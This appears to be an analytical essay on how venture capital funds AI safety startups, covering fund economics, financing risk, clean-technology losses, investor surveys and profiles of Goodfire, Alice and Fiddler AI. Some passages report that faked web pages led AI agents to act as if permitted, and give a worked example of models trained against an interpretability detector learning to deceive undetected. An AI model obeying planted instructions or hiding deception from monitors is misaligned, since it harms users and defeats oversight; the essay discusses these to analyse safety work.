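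| Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, 2025 | $390,000 on average | A non-profit's work for a limited period |
| UK AI Security Institute seed grant | Up to £200,000 | A project to protect systems that society depends on |
| AI Forge award (US government) | About $1.5 million | A year of university-led research |
| Venture round for a safety company, 2025 | $9 million at the median | A company's product, staff and sales |

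The median venture round is as large as 23 average grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it would not fund 23 times as much research, because a startup also has to develop a product and find customers. Suppose a startup raises $9 million and spends 40% on engineers who improve its safety methods, 35% on sales and marketing, and 25% on serving customers. The market count would include all $9 million as safety funding, although only $3.6 million would go toward better methods.

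The other $5.4 million can also contribute to safety, since a monitoring tool prevents harm only if somebody installs it. Whether sales spending should count as safety spending depends on whether the method works and whether customers would otherwise have gone without it.

Grants pay for a lot of work that no company could easily sell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, gives priority to speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The fund has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI developers check one another's security before releasing models. Astralis pays for cooperation on AI safety between countries, including China. Any customers for this work would be governments and the public. A smaller fund supports research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown by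 humans. In its first round, it gave eight of more than 100 applicants a total of $132,000, barely 1% of a median venture round.

Public programmes overlap more with startups' work. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US research agencies, funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness, and the startup Goodfire sells products based on interpretability. But university groups normally publish their methods, which a company may not do.

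Developers can give the safety researchers they fund constant access to the newest models and the ability to change how those models run, which outside funders mostly can't. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's systems checks what its AI agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. It stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review around 50 of the most urgent. A startup could sell similar monitors to other companies. When a developer builds its own, the work may protect more people than a startup's product would, but it doesn't count as venture capital funding for safety.

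The categories are also less separate than the totals suggest. Coefficient's new programme for founders, Project Tailwind, offers grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million, in stages it calls pre-seed, seed and scale. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution was larger than any safety startup's round on New Market Pitch's lists. Apollo Research has received grants from a German foundation. If it sold shares to pay for its tests instead, venture capital's representation ratio would rise even if the tests stayed the same.

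## Why investors favour returns within a fund's lifetime

A venture firm has to return cash to its limited partners, so it judges a startup by how much somebody will eventually pay for it, and how soon. Venture investors often hold shares for a decade, so people who want more money for safety research are only partly right when they conclude, as they often do, that these investors are too impatient to provide it. Investors are much less willing to fund a company that has nothing to show after two years, or one that could never be worth more than a few hundred million dollars.

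### How long investors wait

A venture fund is usually a ten-year partnership. The firm invests in ten to twenty startups over the first five years and spends the other five collecting returns, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016), a study of clean-energy startups. If some companies remain unsold at the end, the firm can extend the fund. Fund documents typically allow two one-year extensions, and venture funds are among the most likely to allow three, according to *Extending Fund Lifespans* (2024), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. A venture firm usually owns only a minority of each company, so it can't decide alone when to sell.

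Only about 7% of venture funds wind up within ten years, and the median fund takes slightly more than 14, according to Institutional Investor's *The New Reality of the 14-Year Venture Capital Fund*. MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* finds that the average age of the investments venture funds still hold rose from around two years in 2000 to almost six in 2025. The median time to exit for unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, was 9.2 years, according to PitchBook data cited in Marquette Associates' *The VC Convergence Era*. A safety startup that took eight years to become valuable would not be unusual.

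The pressure comes sooner because a venture firm has to raise its next fund long before it has sold most of the companies in the current one. By then it has usually returned little cash to its investors. *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital*, by Walker of the fund administrator Carta, reports that after five years about half of venture funds have returned some of their limited partners' money, and only 7–8% have returned all of it. Funds that began in 2019 did worse. Only 36% paid out anything in their first five years, according to Carta's *Why VC Is So Hard in One Chart Two Reasons*.

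The firm therefore has to rely on valuations. If it owns shares that cost $4 million, and new investors pay three times as much per share in the next round, the firm can report a holding of $12 million without selling any. This gives it a reason to choose companies that will soon raise money again at a higher price. In Carta's *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More*, the median age of companies raising money in 2025 was 1.3 years at seed, 2.8 at Series A, 4.7 at Series B and 6.2 at Series C. Founders have to win over new investors roughly every two years. An interpretability startup whose method will take five years to work therefore needs earlier results that impress people outside the field.

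The median fund from the past decade has so far paid out less than its limited partners put in, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), which draws on PitchBook and NVCA's data. Limited partners have also become more cautious in response, favouring firms they already know. PitchBook and NVCA report that US firms raising their fourth fund or a later one took 88.2% of the money in the first nine months of 2026, and first-time funds about 4.5%. A new firm specialising in safety would compete for that 4.5%, and would then need early successes to raise a second fund.

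### What a fund needs from each company

A fund's return target determines which companies are worth its attention. Take a $200 million fund that aims to return three times its money and owns 20% of each company at exit:

> Total exits needed = $200 million × 3 ÷ 20% = $3 billion

A safety startup that sells for $300 million brings the fund $60 million, a tenth of its target. If the fund holds twenty companies, half of them would have to do equally well to reach the target, but Gaddy and colleagues note that venture investors expect most of their companies to fail.

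These figures understate the exits the fund needs. Later rounds reduce early investors' stakes, and Gaddy and colleagues assume that Series A investors own 12% by the time of exit. With that stake, the fund would need $5 billion of exits and would get only $36 million from the $300 million sale. The venture firm also typically keeps 20% of the profit, so it would take $80 million of the $600 million and leave the limited partners with 2.6 times their money. To return three times their money after the firm's share, the fund would need $3.5 billion of exits, even with 20% stakes. Walker's *What Top 10 Percent VC Fund Performance Actually Looks Like* reports that only the top 10–15% of funds return three times their money.

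Delay makes the same multiple less attractive. If limited partners paid in everything on the first day and got everything back on the last, tripling their money would earn them 11.6% a year over ten years but only 8.2% a year over 14.

Because most companies fail, one or two have to make up for the losses on all the rest. Returns are similarly concentrated across the whole market, where SpaceX's stock-market listing accounted for $1.7 trillion of the $2.19 trillion in US exits in the first half of 2026 (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026). SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup, for $60 billion. A fund that owned a fifth of Cursor would receive SpaceX shares worth $12 billion, twenty times the $600 million target in the example.

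When a few exits are that large, an investor cares more about how big a company could become than about how likely it is to succeed. For example, a fund might have $10 million to invest in one of two startups, and would own 20% of either at exit. The safety startup has a 40% chance of selling for $300 million, so the fund would receive $24 million on average. The other has a 3% chance of a $10 billion exit, so the fund would receive $60 million on average. An investor who wants the highest average return will choose the second startup, even though it is much more likely to fail.

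The safety startup is still a good investment, since it more than doubles the fund's money on average. How much a fund wants it depends largely on the fund's size:

| Size of fund | Target at three times its money | Exits needed with 20% stakes | Part of the target that a $300 million sale supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $150 million | $750 million | 40% |
| $200 million | $600 million | $3 billion | 10% |
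| $2 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion | 1% |

The median US venture fund that closed in the first half of 2026 had only $10.8 million, so even a 2% stake in a company that sells for $300 million would return more than half of the fund. But the 6% of funds with at least $500 million raised 78.1% of the US total in the first nine months of the year. A $300 million sale of a safety company would therefore be a good result for most venture funds but make little difference to the large funds that hold most of the money.

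Large firms do buy small stakes in young companies. Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion for its funds in the first half of 2026 and was among the most active US seed investors that spring, with 32 deals. A seed investment costs a firm of that size very little and gives it an early position in a company that might later need hundreds of millions of dollars. A safety startup can get this money too, but its founders have to describe a path to a multi-billion-dollar business, which pushes them towards products with thousands of customers.

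### Staged funding and the risk that later investors withdraw

Venture firms invest in stages so that they can stop if the early results are bad. The drawback is that a company may run out of money because investors refuse to fund the next stage, even though its prospects haven't changed. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) calls this financing risk.

Their mathematical model follows a startup that must clear one hurdle, such as showing that a drug works in animals. Each attempt costs a fixed amount and can end in failure, a sale to a larger company, or an unclear result that requires another payment. Before paying, investors use a public signal of market sentiment to predict whether others will invest in the next period. If they expect others to stay away, they stay away too, because a payment now may be wasted. This fear can therefore be self-fulfilling, even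 though capital is never scarce in the model.

Investors could protect a company by giving it all the money at the start, but then they could no longer stop after a bad result. An example with invented numbers shows why this hurts experimental work most. A research startup needs $10 million for a first stage, which has a 50% chance of promising results. Another $10 million then has a 60% chance of producing a company worth $60 million. If investors can count on the second payment, the project's expected profit is

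> 50% × (60% × $60 million − $10 million) − $10 million = $3 million

A second startup wants to build a chatbot filter. Its first $10 million has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, another $10 million is certain to produce a company worth $25 million. The table shows each project's expected profit in millions of dollars, assuming that a startup with all $20 million in hand will spend it whatever happens.

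| How investors pay | Research startup | Filter startup |
|---|---|---|
| In two stages, with the second payment certain if the first stage succeeds | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| In two stages, with a one-in-four chance that nobody makes the second payment | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| All $20 million at the start | −2.0 | 2.5 |

Investors can cheaply protect the filter startup from a downturn by paying in advance. Doing the same for the research startup would give up the right to stop halfway, which is what made it worth funding. So a modest fear of a downturn can end investment in the research startup while barely affecting investment in the filter startup.

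The model doesn't measure how often this happens. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite their 2013 study of actual deals, which found that startups funded in boom years were more likely to fail, but that the successful ones were worth more and produced more patents. This is consistent with booms allowing investors to fund more experimental companies. At the end of 2025, 41% of unicorns in the United States had raised no new money since at least 2022, according to an earlier *Monitor* from PitchBook and NVCA (2026). Some may not have needed it, but according to the mid-2026 edition, companies unable to raise more have lost much of their value.

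If the model is right, radical AI research should have been much easier to fund in 2026 than in the slump of 2023. Ben Weiss (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Mirendil, an AI research company in San Francisco, raised a $200 million seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins in June 2026. The median US seed round that year was about $3 million. A round as large as Mirendil's can keep a company going through several bad years. If the boom ended, safety startups that had raised only a few million dollars would be at risk, and the most experimental would lose their funding first.

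Asking venture firms to be more patient might not get more radical projects funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* analyses investors who promise to keep backing a company after early failures. The promise costs an investor more when failure is more likely, so investors who make it choose less radical projects, while those who are quick to abandon failures can fund more radical ones. If all investors make the promise to attract founders, nobody may be left to fund the most radical ideas.

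### The losses in clean technology

Clean energy is the best-documented case of venture capital entering a field with large public benefits and then leaving it. Investors put $25 billion into clean-technology startups from 2006 to 2011 and lost more than half of it. Annual funding fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013, and the number of companies founded each year fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013.

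To find out what went wrong, Gaddy and colleagues used public data on clean-technology, software and medical companies that raised a Series A between 2006 and 2011 to estimate what those investors had got back by the end of 2014. More than 90% of the clean-technology companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment. Clean-technology companies developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned about 17 cents per dollar, and those combining existing hardware in new ways returned 5 cents. Clean-technology software companies returned about $3.50 per dollar.

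The method makes slow companies look like failed ones. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding, because over 80% of the companies that achieved either had done so within that time. A company living on sales or grants while it finished a difficult technology would count as a total loss. The study's date range also excludes Tesla, which raised its Series A in 2004 and, by their estimate, returned about 26 times the money. The study is therefore good evidence that investors lost money over the period they were prepared to wait, but weaker evidence that the technologies had no long-term value. The journal version by Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017) reports the same overall loss.

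Gaddy and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a poor fit with venture capital, although cheap natural gas, Chinese solar panels and the financial crisis all contributed. The science took longer than the three to five years investors preferred. Companies needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the technology. They sold into commodity markets, where a solar panel earned no more than its cheapest equivalent. The utilities and industrial companies that might have acquired them seldom wanted risky startups.

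Medical startups also need years of science and expensive production, yet they did better than clean technology startups. Gaddy and colleagues attribute this to large drug companies, which often acquire a startup once its drug has passed some regulatory tests, long before anyone can sell it. About 6% of the medical startups were acquired on good terms, compared with fewer than 4% in clean technology. Because one or two successes pay for a whole fund, even this small difference can decide whether the fund makes money.

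By these standards safety startups are a better prospect than solar companies were. Most sell software and need no factories. They also have wealthy potential buyers, as OpenAI's interest in Goodfire showed. Their closest parallel with solar companies is the commodity problem. Customers paid solar companies for electricity but nothing extra for the cleaner air everybody else enjoyed. A safety company likewise earns only what its work is worth to its customers.

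Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argue in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, a 2020 review of research on the industry, that venture capital suits only a very narrow band of technologies and that a small number of investors decide where much of the money goes. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of all new money for US venture funds, according to the *Monitor* from PitchBook and NVCA (2026). If those five see no large business in a kind of safety research, a founder working on it has far fewer potential investors than the industry's total funding suggests.

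### Whether time is the real obstacle

Venture investors have funded companies in several fields that were many years from earning anything, including Safe Superintelligence. Biotechnology startups need years of trials before they can sell a drug. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, raised more than $1.8 billion in 2021 with no power plant in operation.

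These companies could charge for most of what they produced, whereas rivals can use a published safety method for free. A patent lets the owner of a new drug keep competitors out for years. A working fusion plant would sell electricity into one of the world's largest markets. Safe Superintelligence's investors would own part of the value of any superintelligence the company built.

A rough calculation separates the effect of waiting from the effect of being unable to charge. Say that a safety method costs $50 million to develop, has a one-in-five chance of working, and would be worth $10 billion to the world. Investors want a return of 25% a year. If they own the whole company, the value it must reach on success is

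> Value needed = $50 million × 1.25^(years of waiting) ÷ 20%

This comes to $250 million with no wait at all, $610 million after four years and about $1.5 billion after eight. Whether investors will fund the work then depends on how much of the $10 billion the company can collect:

| Part of the benefit the company can charge for | Value of the company if the method works | Longest wait investors would accept |
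|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | About nine years |
| 5% | $500 million | About three years |
| 1% | $100 million | None, since even instant success would be worth too little |

More patience would not make the project in the bottom row a viable investment, and the project in the top row needs little. Time matters most for projects between these two, which customers would pay for if they arrived soon. A fund could support more of them if it had a longer life, or if its limited partners would accept 10% a year instead of 25%. At 10%, the project in the middle row could take about seven years.

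The two obstacles are also connected, because a company's ability to charge can change while its investors wait. A law that required outside tests, or made developers liable for more of the harm their models cause, would turn some of the shared benefit into revenue for safety companies. But a startup that depends on such a law has to survive until it passes. Its investors are betting on politics as well as science, and they can't tell at the next funding round whether the bet is going well. Clean-technology investors lost money despite unusually strong political support, including more than $100 billion for clean energy in the US stimulus programme.

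### What investors say and what they do

In the best-known survey on the subject, most venture investors said responsible AI is good business. Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, two networks that promote responsible and socially useful investing, ran the survey with Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data. They collected answers from 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 investors and limited partners, according to the institute's own announcement, *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026).

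The questions covered how firms check companies' use of AI before investing, how well they understand regulation, what obstacles they face and what their limited partners expect. The main results come from Fehlinger and from ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe Venture's research lead:

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| See a significant opportunity in companies that supply tools for responsible AI | 91% |
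| See an investment opportunity in companies that make responsibility central to what they offer | 84% |
| Believe companies with stronger responsible AI practices will do better financially | 73% |
| Feel their firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% |
| Rate their firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good" | 14% |

Fewer than half of investors include responsible AI in the checks they make before investing, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026), whose author also helps run a Reframe Venture programme.

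The sample can't represent the industry. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the organisers distributed the survey through their own networks. Reframe Venture has more than 500 venture members and ImpactVC more than 700. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) reported 50 replies and openly asked for 100, but only six more arrived. People who join a responsible-investing network and then volunteer for a survey about responsible AI are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues. The 14% who rated their firm's abilities as good are only eight of the 56 respondents. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 73%.

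The bias is a reason to give less weight to the favourable answers and more to the unfavourable ones. If only one in seven of these investors thinks their firm assesses AI risk well, the share across the whole industry may be even lower, although people who care about a subject may judge themselves more harshly.

The 91% is also hard to reconcile with investors' behaviour, since safety companies received only 0.24% of AI venture money in 2025 under the market count. Respondents may not resemble the people who control most of the money. Some may see an opportunity but few companies worth backing, or expect good businesses that are too small for their funds. Respondents can also call a market promising without investing in it. The questions concern responsible AI in general, so a respondent could have been thinking of software for keeping audit records and have no interest in research on catastrophic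 risk.

Limited partners have similar concerns and gaps. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of the American and European limited partners in an earlier survey considered the harm that data and AI do to outsiders a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19% felt they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. Pressure from limited partners could matter a great deal, because a venture firm can't raise its next fund without them. About half of the venture investors in the 2026 survey expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. Questions about AI risk may lead a firm to check its companies more carefully, but they don't lower the return it must deliver.

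Studies of firms' public statements give a much less favourable picture than the surveys. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Silicon Shadows* examined 12 leading venture firms and startup accelerators that invest in generative AI. Three mentioned a public commitment to consider responsible technology, and one said it checked for human-rights problems before investing. Some investors are openly hostile to such efforts. Amnesty International USA's *Digitally Divided* (2023) records that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, attacked "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" in 2023. Yet his firm invested early in Safe Superintelligence, which suggests that an investor who dislikes the language of safety will still fund a company that uses it if the possible return is large enough.

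## What safety startups sell and whether they keep to safety

Safety work is easiest to turn into a product when customers can foresee a particular failure and would pay to avoid it. Adversarial testing, monitoring and controls on what AI agents can access all fit that description, but interpretability research fits it less well. Goodfire, Alice and Fiddler AI each started with a different problem and have since changed what they sell.

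### Goodfire and interpretability

Goodfire started in San Francisco in June 2024 as a public benefit corporation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. When the company announced its $7 million seed round that August, it presented interpretability as a way to debug models and cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour.

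Its first product, Ember, came out in December 2024. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture firm, describes Ember as a hosted tool for changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its "features" directly. Features are patterns that interpretability researchers try to isolate in a model's internal activity, each corresponding to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. If a chatbot kept flattering people, for example, a developer could look for the feature active during flattery and turn it down.

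Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as one of the company's earliest collaborators. Ten months later, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. The announcement of that round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists partners and research results but no revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of the valuation rests on sales.

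By then Goodfire had two lines of business. One, which it calls intentional design, uses a model's internals to guide its training. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's rate of invented facts this way. The other is scientific discovery. Working with the company Prima Mente, Goodfire examined a model trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA) and found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease. This is medical research, but the same $150 million funds both it and the safety work.

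Silico, the newer product, has users in life sciences, robotics and language-model research, according to the market-research firm Verdantix. Individual researchers can download it, and companies can run it on their own machines and also buy consulting.

Goodfire still publishes a lot. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and had then tested fixes that kept the other benefits of training. Anyone can repeat this kind of work because the models and data are open.

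A post by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata had a more mixed reception. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that neural networks may be less tangled than researchers believe. One neuron in an old image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, which looked like evidence of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers were enthusiastic, but Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model. If Hilton is right, Goodfire's customers are buying partial explanations, which can help fix a particular fault but aren't enough to certify that a model is safe.

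### Alice and adversarial testing

Before it moved into AI safety, Alice helped online platforms find disinformation, child abuse, terrorism, hate speech and fraud. It started in 2018 as ActiveFence. FinSMEs' *ActiveFence Raises $100M in Funding* covers its first two large rounds, which totaled $100 million. A $140 million round in August 2026 brought its total funding to $280 million, so other rounds must have supplied about $40 million.

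When the company changed direction, it reused Rabbit Hole, its archive of online abuse, as a source of attacks for testing AI models. Alice says it turns real-world attacks into tests, uses the tests to improve its guardrails, and updates both based on how models behave in use. The company took the name Alice in January 2026, when it listed Amazon, TikTok, Nvidia, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs among its customers, according to TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026). By August it was working with eight of the ten leading AI developers.

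Alice's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) is approaching $100 million. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* puts its valuation at $800 million, about eight times that revenue. Alice reports that its AI business has grown by more than 500% in two years, but not how large that business is. If revenue from that business had grown from $5 million to $30 million, for example, about 70% of Alice's revenue would still come from elsewhere, mainly its older work for platforms.

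Alice employs more than 150 researchers and publishes some of their findings. In November 2026 it released a benchmark that tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts. Half of all the outputs were unsafe, and high refusal rates made some models look safer than they were. Suppose one model refuses 600 of 1,000 prompts and another refuses only 200. The first looks more cautious, but if it produces 350 unsafe images and the second produces 160, it has produced more than twice as many.

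Buyers and researchers can learn from such a comparison without paying, but Alice sells remedies for the faults it finds and has at least one image-model developer as a customer. Rabbit Hole and much of the testing remain private. The Next Web reports that Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested.

### Fiddler AI and explanations

Fiddler AI began in 2018 with software for explaining individual predictions, the kind a bank needs when a model rejects a loan. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software reveals an applicant's details to the model one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order:

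> Contribution of an input = average change in the prediction when that input is revealed

Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 10% chance of default and a particular applicant 30%. It predicts 16% when given only that applicant's income, and 20% when given only the debts. If income comes first, it adds 6 points and debts add 14. If debts come first, each adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, income adds 8 points and debts add 12, which together explain the 20-point difference.

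Two of Fiddler's early researchers, Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, showed in 2019 that small changes in how analysts set up this calculation, such as a different comparison group, can greatly change the answer. If the same person is compared with approved applicants, whose average risk is 4%, income might add 15 points and the debts 11. Both explanations would be correct, but they suggest different advice to the applicant.

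The computation this method requires also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have two possible orders, while ten have more than 3.6 million, so software has to estimate the average from a sample. A chatbot's prompt can contain thousands of words, and a list of each word's contribution would be hard to use.

That may be one reason explanations have become part of a broader monitoring product. New Market Pitch now lists Fiddler under monitoring and under model risk management for regulated industries, not under interpretability. Monitoring software records what a model did, checks for invented facts and falling accuracy, and tracks an agent through the steps of a task. Likely buyers include banks, insurers and healthcare companies, which have to justify their models to outsiders.

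Fiddler raised a $30 million Series C in January 2026, a fifth of what Goodfire raised a month later, although Fiddler is about six years older. Fiddler's backers include the investment arms of the consultancy Capgemini, the advertising group Dentsu and the electronics maker LG. These companies could use monitoring tools themselves or recommend them to clients.

### The pull towards security

AI security accounted for more than one in three seed deals among US cybersecurity startups in the third quarter of 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). The figure comes from the investment firm DataTribe, which sorted US cybersecurity seed deals from PitchBook's data into categories. Most of the AI security companies were developing ways to secure AI agents. DataTribe counted companies that use AI to run security operations separately.

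DataTribe invests in young cybersecurity companies, as Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) points out, so it benefits from interest in the field. But DataTribe also reported that the number of cybersecurity seed deals had fallen for two quarters in a row, while seed deals across all industries were at their highest in about three years. When the total falls, a category's share can rise even if its number of deals does not. If cybersecurity deals fell from 60 to 50 and 18 were for AI security both times, AI security's share would rise from 30% to 36%. The finding also counts deals and not dollars, so one cannot compare it directly with safety's share of AI venture money.

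Startups have good commercial reasons to describe a safety product as security. Corporate security chiefs already have budgets and buy software to stop attacks and leaks. Larger companies also buy security startups, which gives investors the exits they need. In July 2026 the data security company Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security, and two days later Okta said it would acquire Permiso. Both deals brought the buyer technology for securing AI agents.

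Early sales matter more than they used to. DataTribe estimates that a strong Series A now requires about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. A startup that charges $100,000 a year needs 30 customers to reach $3 million. One that tests only the most advanced models might need $500,000 a year from each of six developers, and not many more than six developers build such models.

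Dante Security is an example of the new agent-security companies. It finds the AI agents running inside a company, including those nobody approved, records what each was told to do and what it did, and assigns each a named human owner. Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, reports that Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI and found that faked web pages could get them to do things they would normally refuse, because the agents treated the pages as real permission.

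Products like this deal with some safety problems much better than others:

| Problem | What a security product can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A web page contains hidden instructions for an agent | Filter the page or block the resulting action | Attacks that the filter doesn't recognise |
| An agent can open files it doesn't need | Remove the access | Damage the agent can do with the access it keeps |
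| Employees run agents without approval | Find them and assign an owner | Poor decisions by the owner |
| Training has taught a model to deceive its developer | Record its actions and limit the damage | The cause, and deception that looks like normal work |
| A customer uses AI in a way that harms outsiders | Very little, since the customer sets the rules | Nearly all of the harm |

Security and research on catastrophic risk overlap in the fourth row. An agent that cannot reach a payment system can't misuse it, whether a criminal has tricked the agent or its own training has gone wrong. But most of these products run at the companies that use models, so they would not catch a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems during training. They also mostly look for known kinds of misconduct, and a more capable model may misbehave in other ways.

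### Who creates the demand

Model developers are the most demanding buyers, and only they can give outsiders access to unreleased models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce had agreed to work inside the company. The assessors can get access to partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

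Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work".

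Contract work can still make a model safer, but the developer decides what to buy, and a startup with six possible customers has a strong incentive not to offend any of them. Alice is under less of this pressure because it also sells to platforms and ordinary companies.

Companies that deploy AI are a much larger group of customers, and they buy most readily when a failure costs them money. Pindrop, which verifies callers' voices and detects deepfakes, has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to New Market Pitch. Large retailers can receive more than 1,000 AI-generated calls a day, which makes the cost of fraud easy to show, whereas no similar count exists of the disasters an alignment method prevents.

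Insurers could create demand for safety tools by charging careful customers less. If a company pays $200,000 a year to insure its AI agents, and its insurer offers 25% off to customers that install monitoring, the $50,000 saving would more than cover a $30,000 tool. The insurer would also have a reason to find out which tools work, as in Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance.

So far, it is easier to find insurers that invest in or use safety products than insurers that require other companies to buy them. Phoenix Insurance joined Alice's latest round, and New York Life's venture arm backed Norm Ai, which turns regulations into software agents that check compliance. These investments suggest that insurers expect the market to grow, but they don't show that any insurer yet refuses cover to companies without such tools.

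Companies have been buying because of regulation for longer, mainly in finance. Norm Ai announced $48 million in March 2025 from investors including the financial companies Vanguard, Blackstone and Citi. ValidMind, which helps banks check and document their models, raised an $8.1 million seed round. Neither has to wait for an AI law, because banks already answer to supervisors for many of their decisions. But selling to regulated companies is slow, which helps explain why governance companies have raised less than security companies.

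### The EU's postponement

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to August 2028. The duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight, which are much of what governance software helps companies do.

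The delay hurts small sellers most. A startup that raised $9 million, the median for a safety company in 2025, and spends $500,000 a month has enough money for 18 months. If it expected the law to bring in customers in August 2026, the delay alone would use up $8 million. It would then have to raise more money before the law had produced the revenue a Series A investor wants to see.

Investors who require 25% a year would also value the postponed sales at about 26% less than before, because

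> 1 ÷ 1.25^(16/12) ≈ 0.74

The 26% reduction in value applies only to sales that depend on the deadline, so a seller that expects a fifth of its revenue from the high-risk duties would lose about 5%.

Several things limit the effect. The amendment took effect only days before the original August 2026 deadline, so many careful companies had probably already started to prepare. Large companies need time to list their AI systems and may keep buying. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They include adversarial testing, which Alice and Gray Swan sell. Fiddler's monitoring is useful to banks regardless of the deadline.

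Doubt about the new deadlines may hurt sellers more, because a customer that has seen the EU move a deadline once may wait to see whether it does so again. This gives governance startups another reason to market themselves as selling security or agent control, which customers already budget for.

### Whether startups drift from safety

Goodfire has faced the most serious public criticism of this kind, over the purpose of its research. Many safety researchers want to use interpretability to check whether training has worked, much as a teacher tests students with an exam they haven't seen. If developers also use these tools during training, a model may learn to pass the checks even when training hasn't worked.

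Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, of which 20 deceive users. A detector that reads their internal activity catches 18 of the 20, and the developer trains those 18 until it no longer flags them. If ten have become honest and eight have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses, the detector will report no deception, although ten versions still deceive users: those eight and the two it missed at first.

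Goodfire's *Intentional design* defends work on training by comparing current methods to "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers mostly find out what a model has learned only after training it. Goodfire's approach is to break each change that training would make to the model into parts with recognisable meanings and choose which parts to apply, rather than simply punish whatever a detector flags. The critical post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* acknowledges this difference but leaves open whether it is enough to protect interpretability tools.

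*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends studying such methods. In the comments below it, one critic replied that the objection was to selling them to the leading developers, and another participant thought a plan to do so was unlikely. By November 2026 Goodfire was preparing to work inside OpenAI on "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". This is closer to what the critic feared, but monitoring a training run is different from training a model to satisfy the monitor, and OpenAI has not announced that it will train models that way.

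Whether this counts as drift from safety depends on whether the method works. If it does, Goodfire will have turned a way of inspecting models into a way of making them safer; if not, it will have helped weaken one of the few independent checks on them. The company is only two and a half years old, but it has stayed with interpretability, a better record than critics of venture-backed safety companies would predict.

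Goodfire also turned down OpenAI's approach because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to the reports Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is some evidence of commitment to its mission, since a sale would have given its February investors about four times their money within a year, but founders who expected a higher price later would also have refused.

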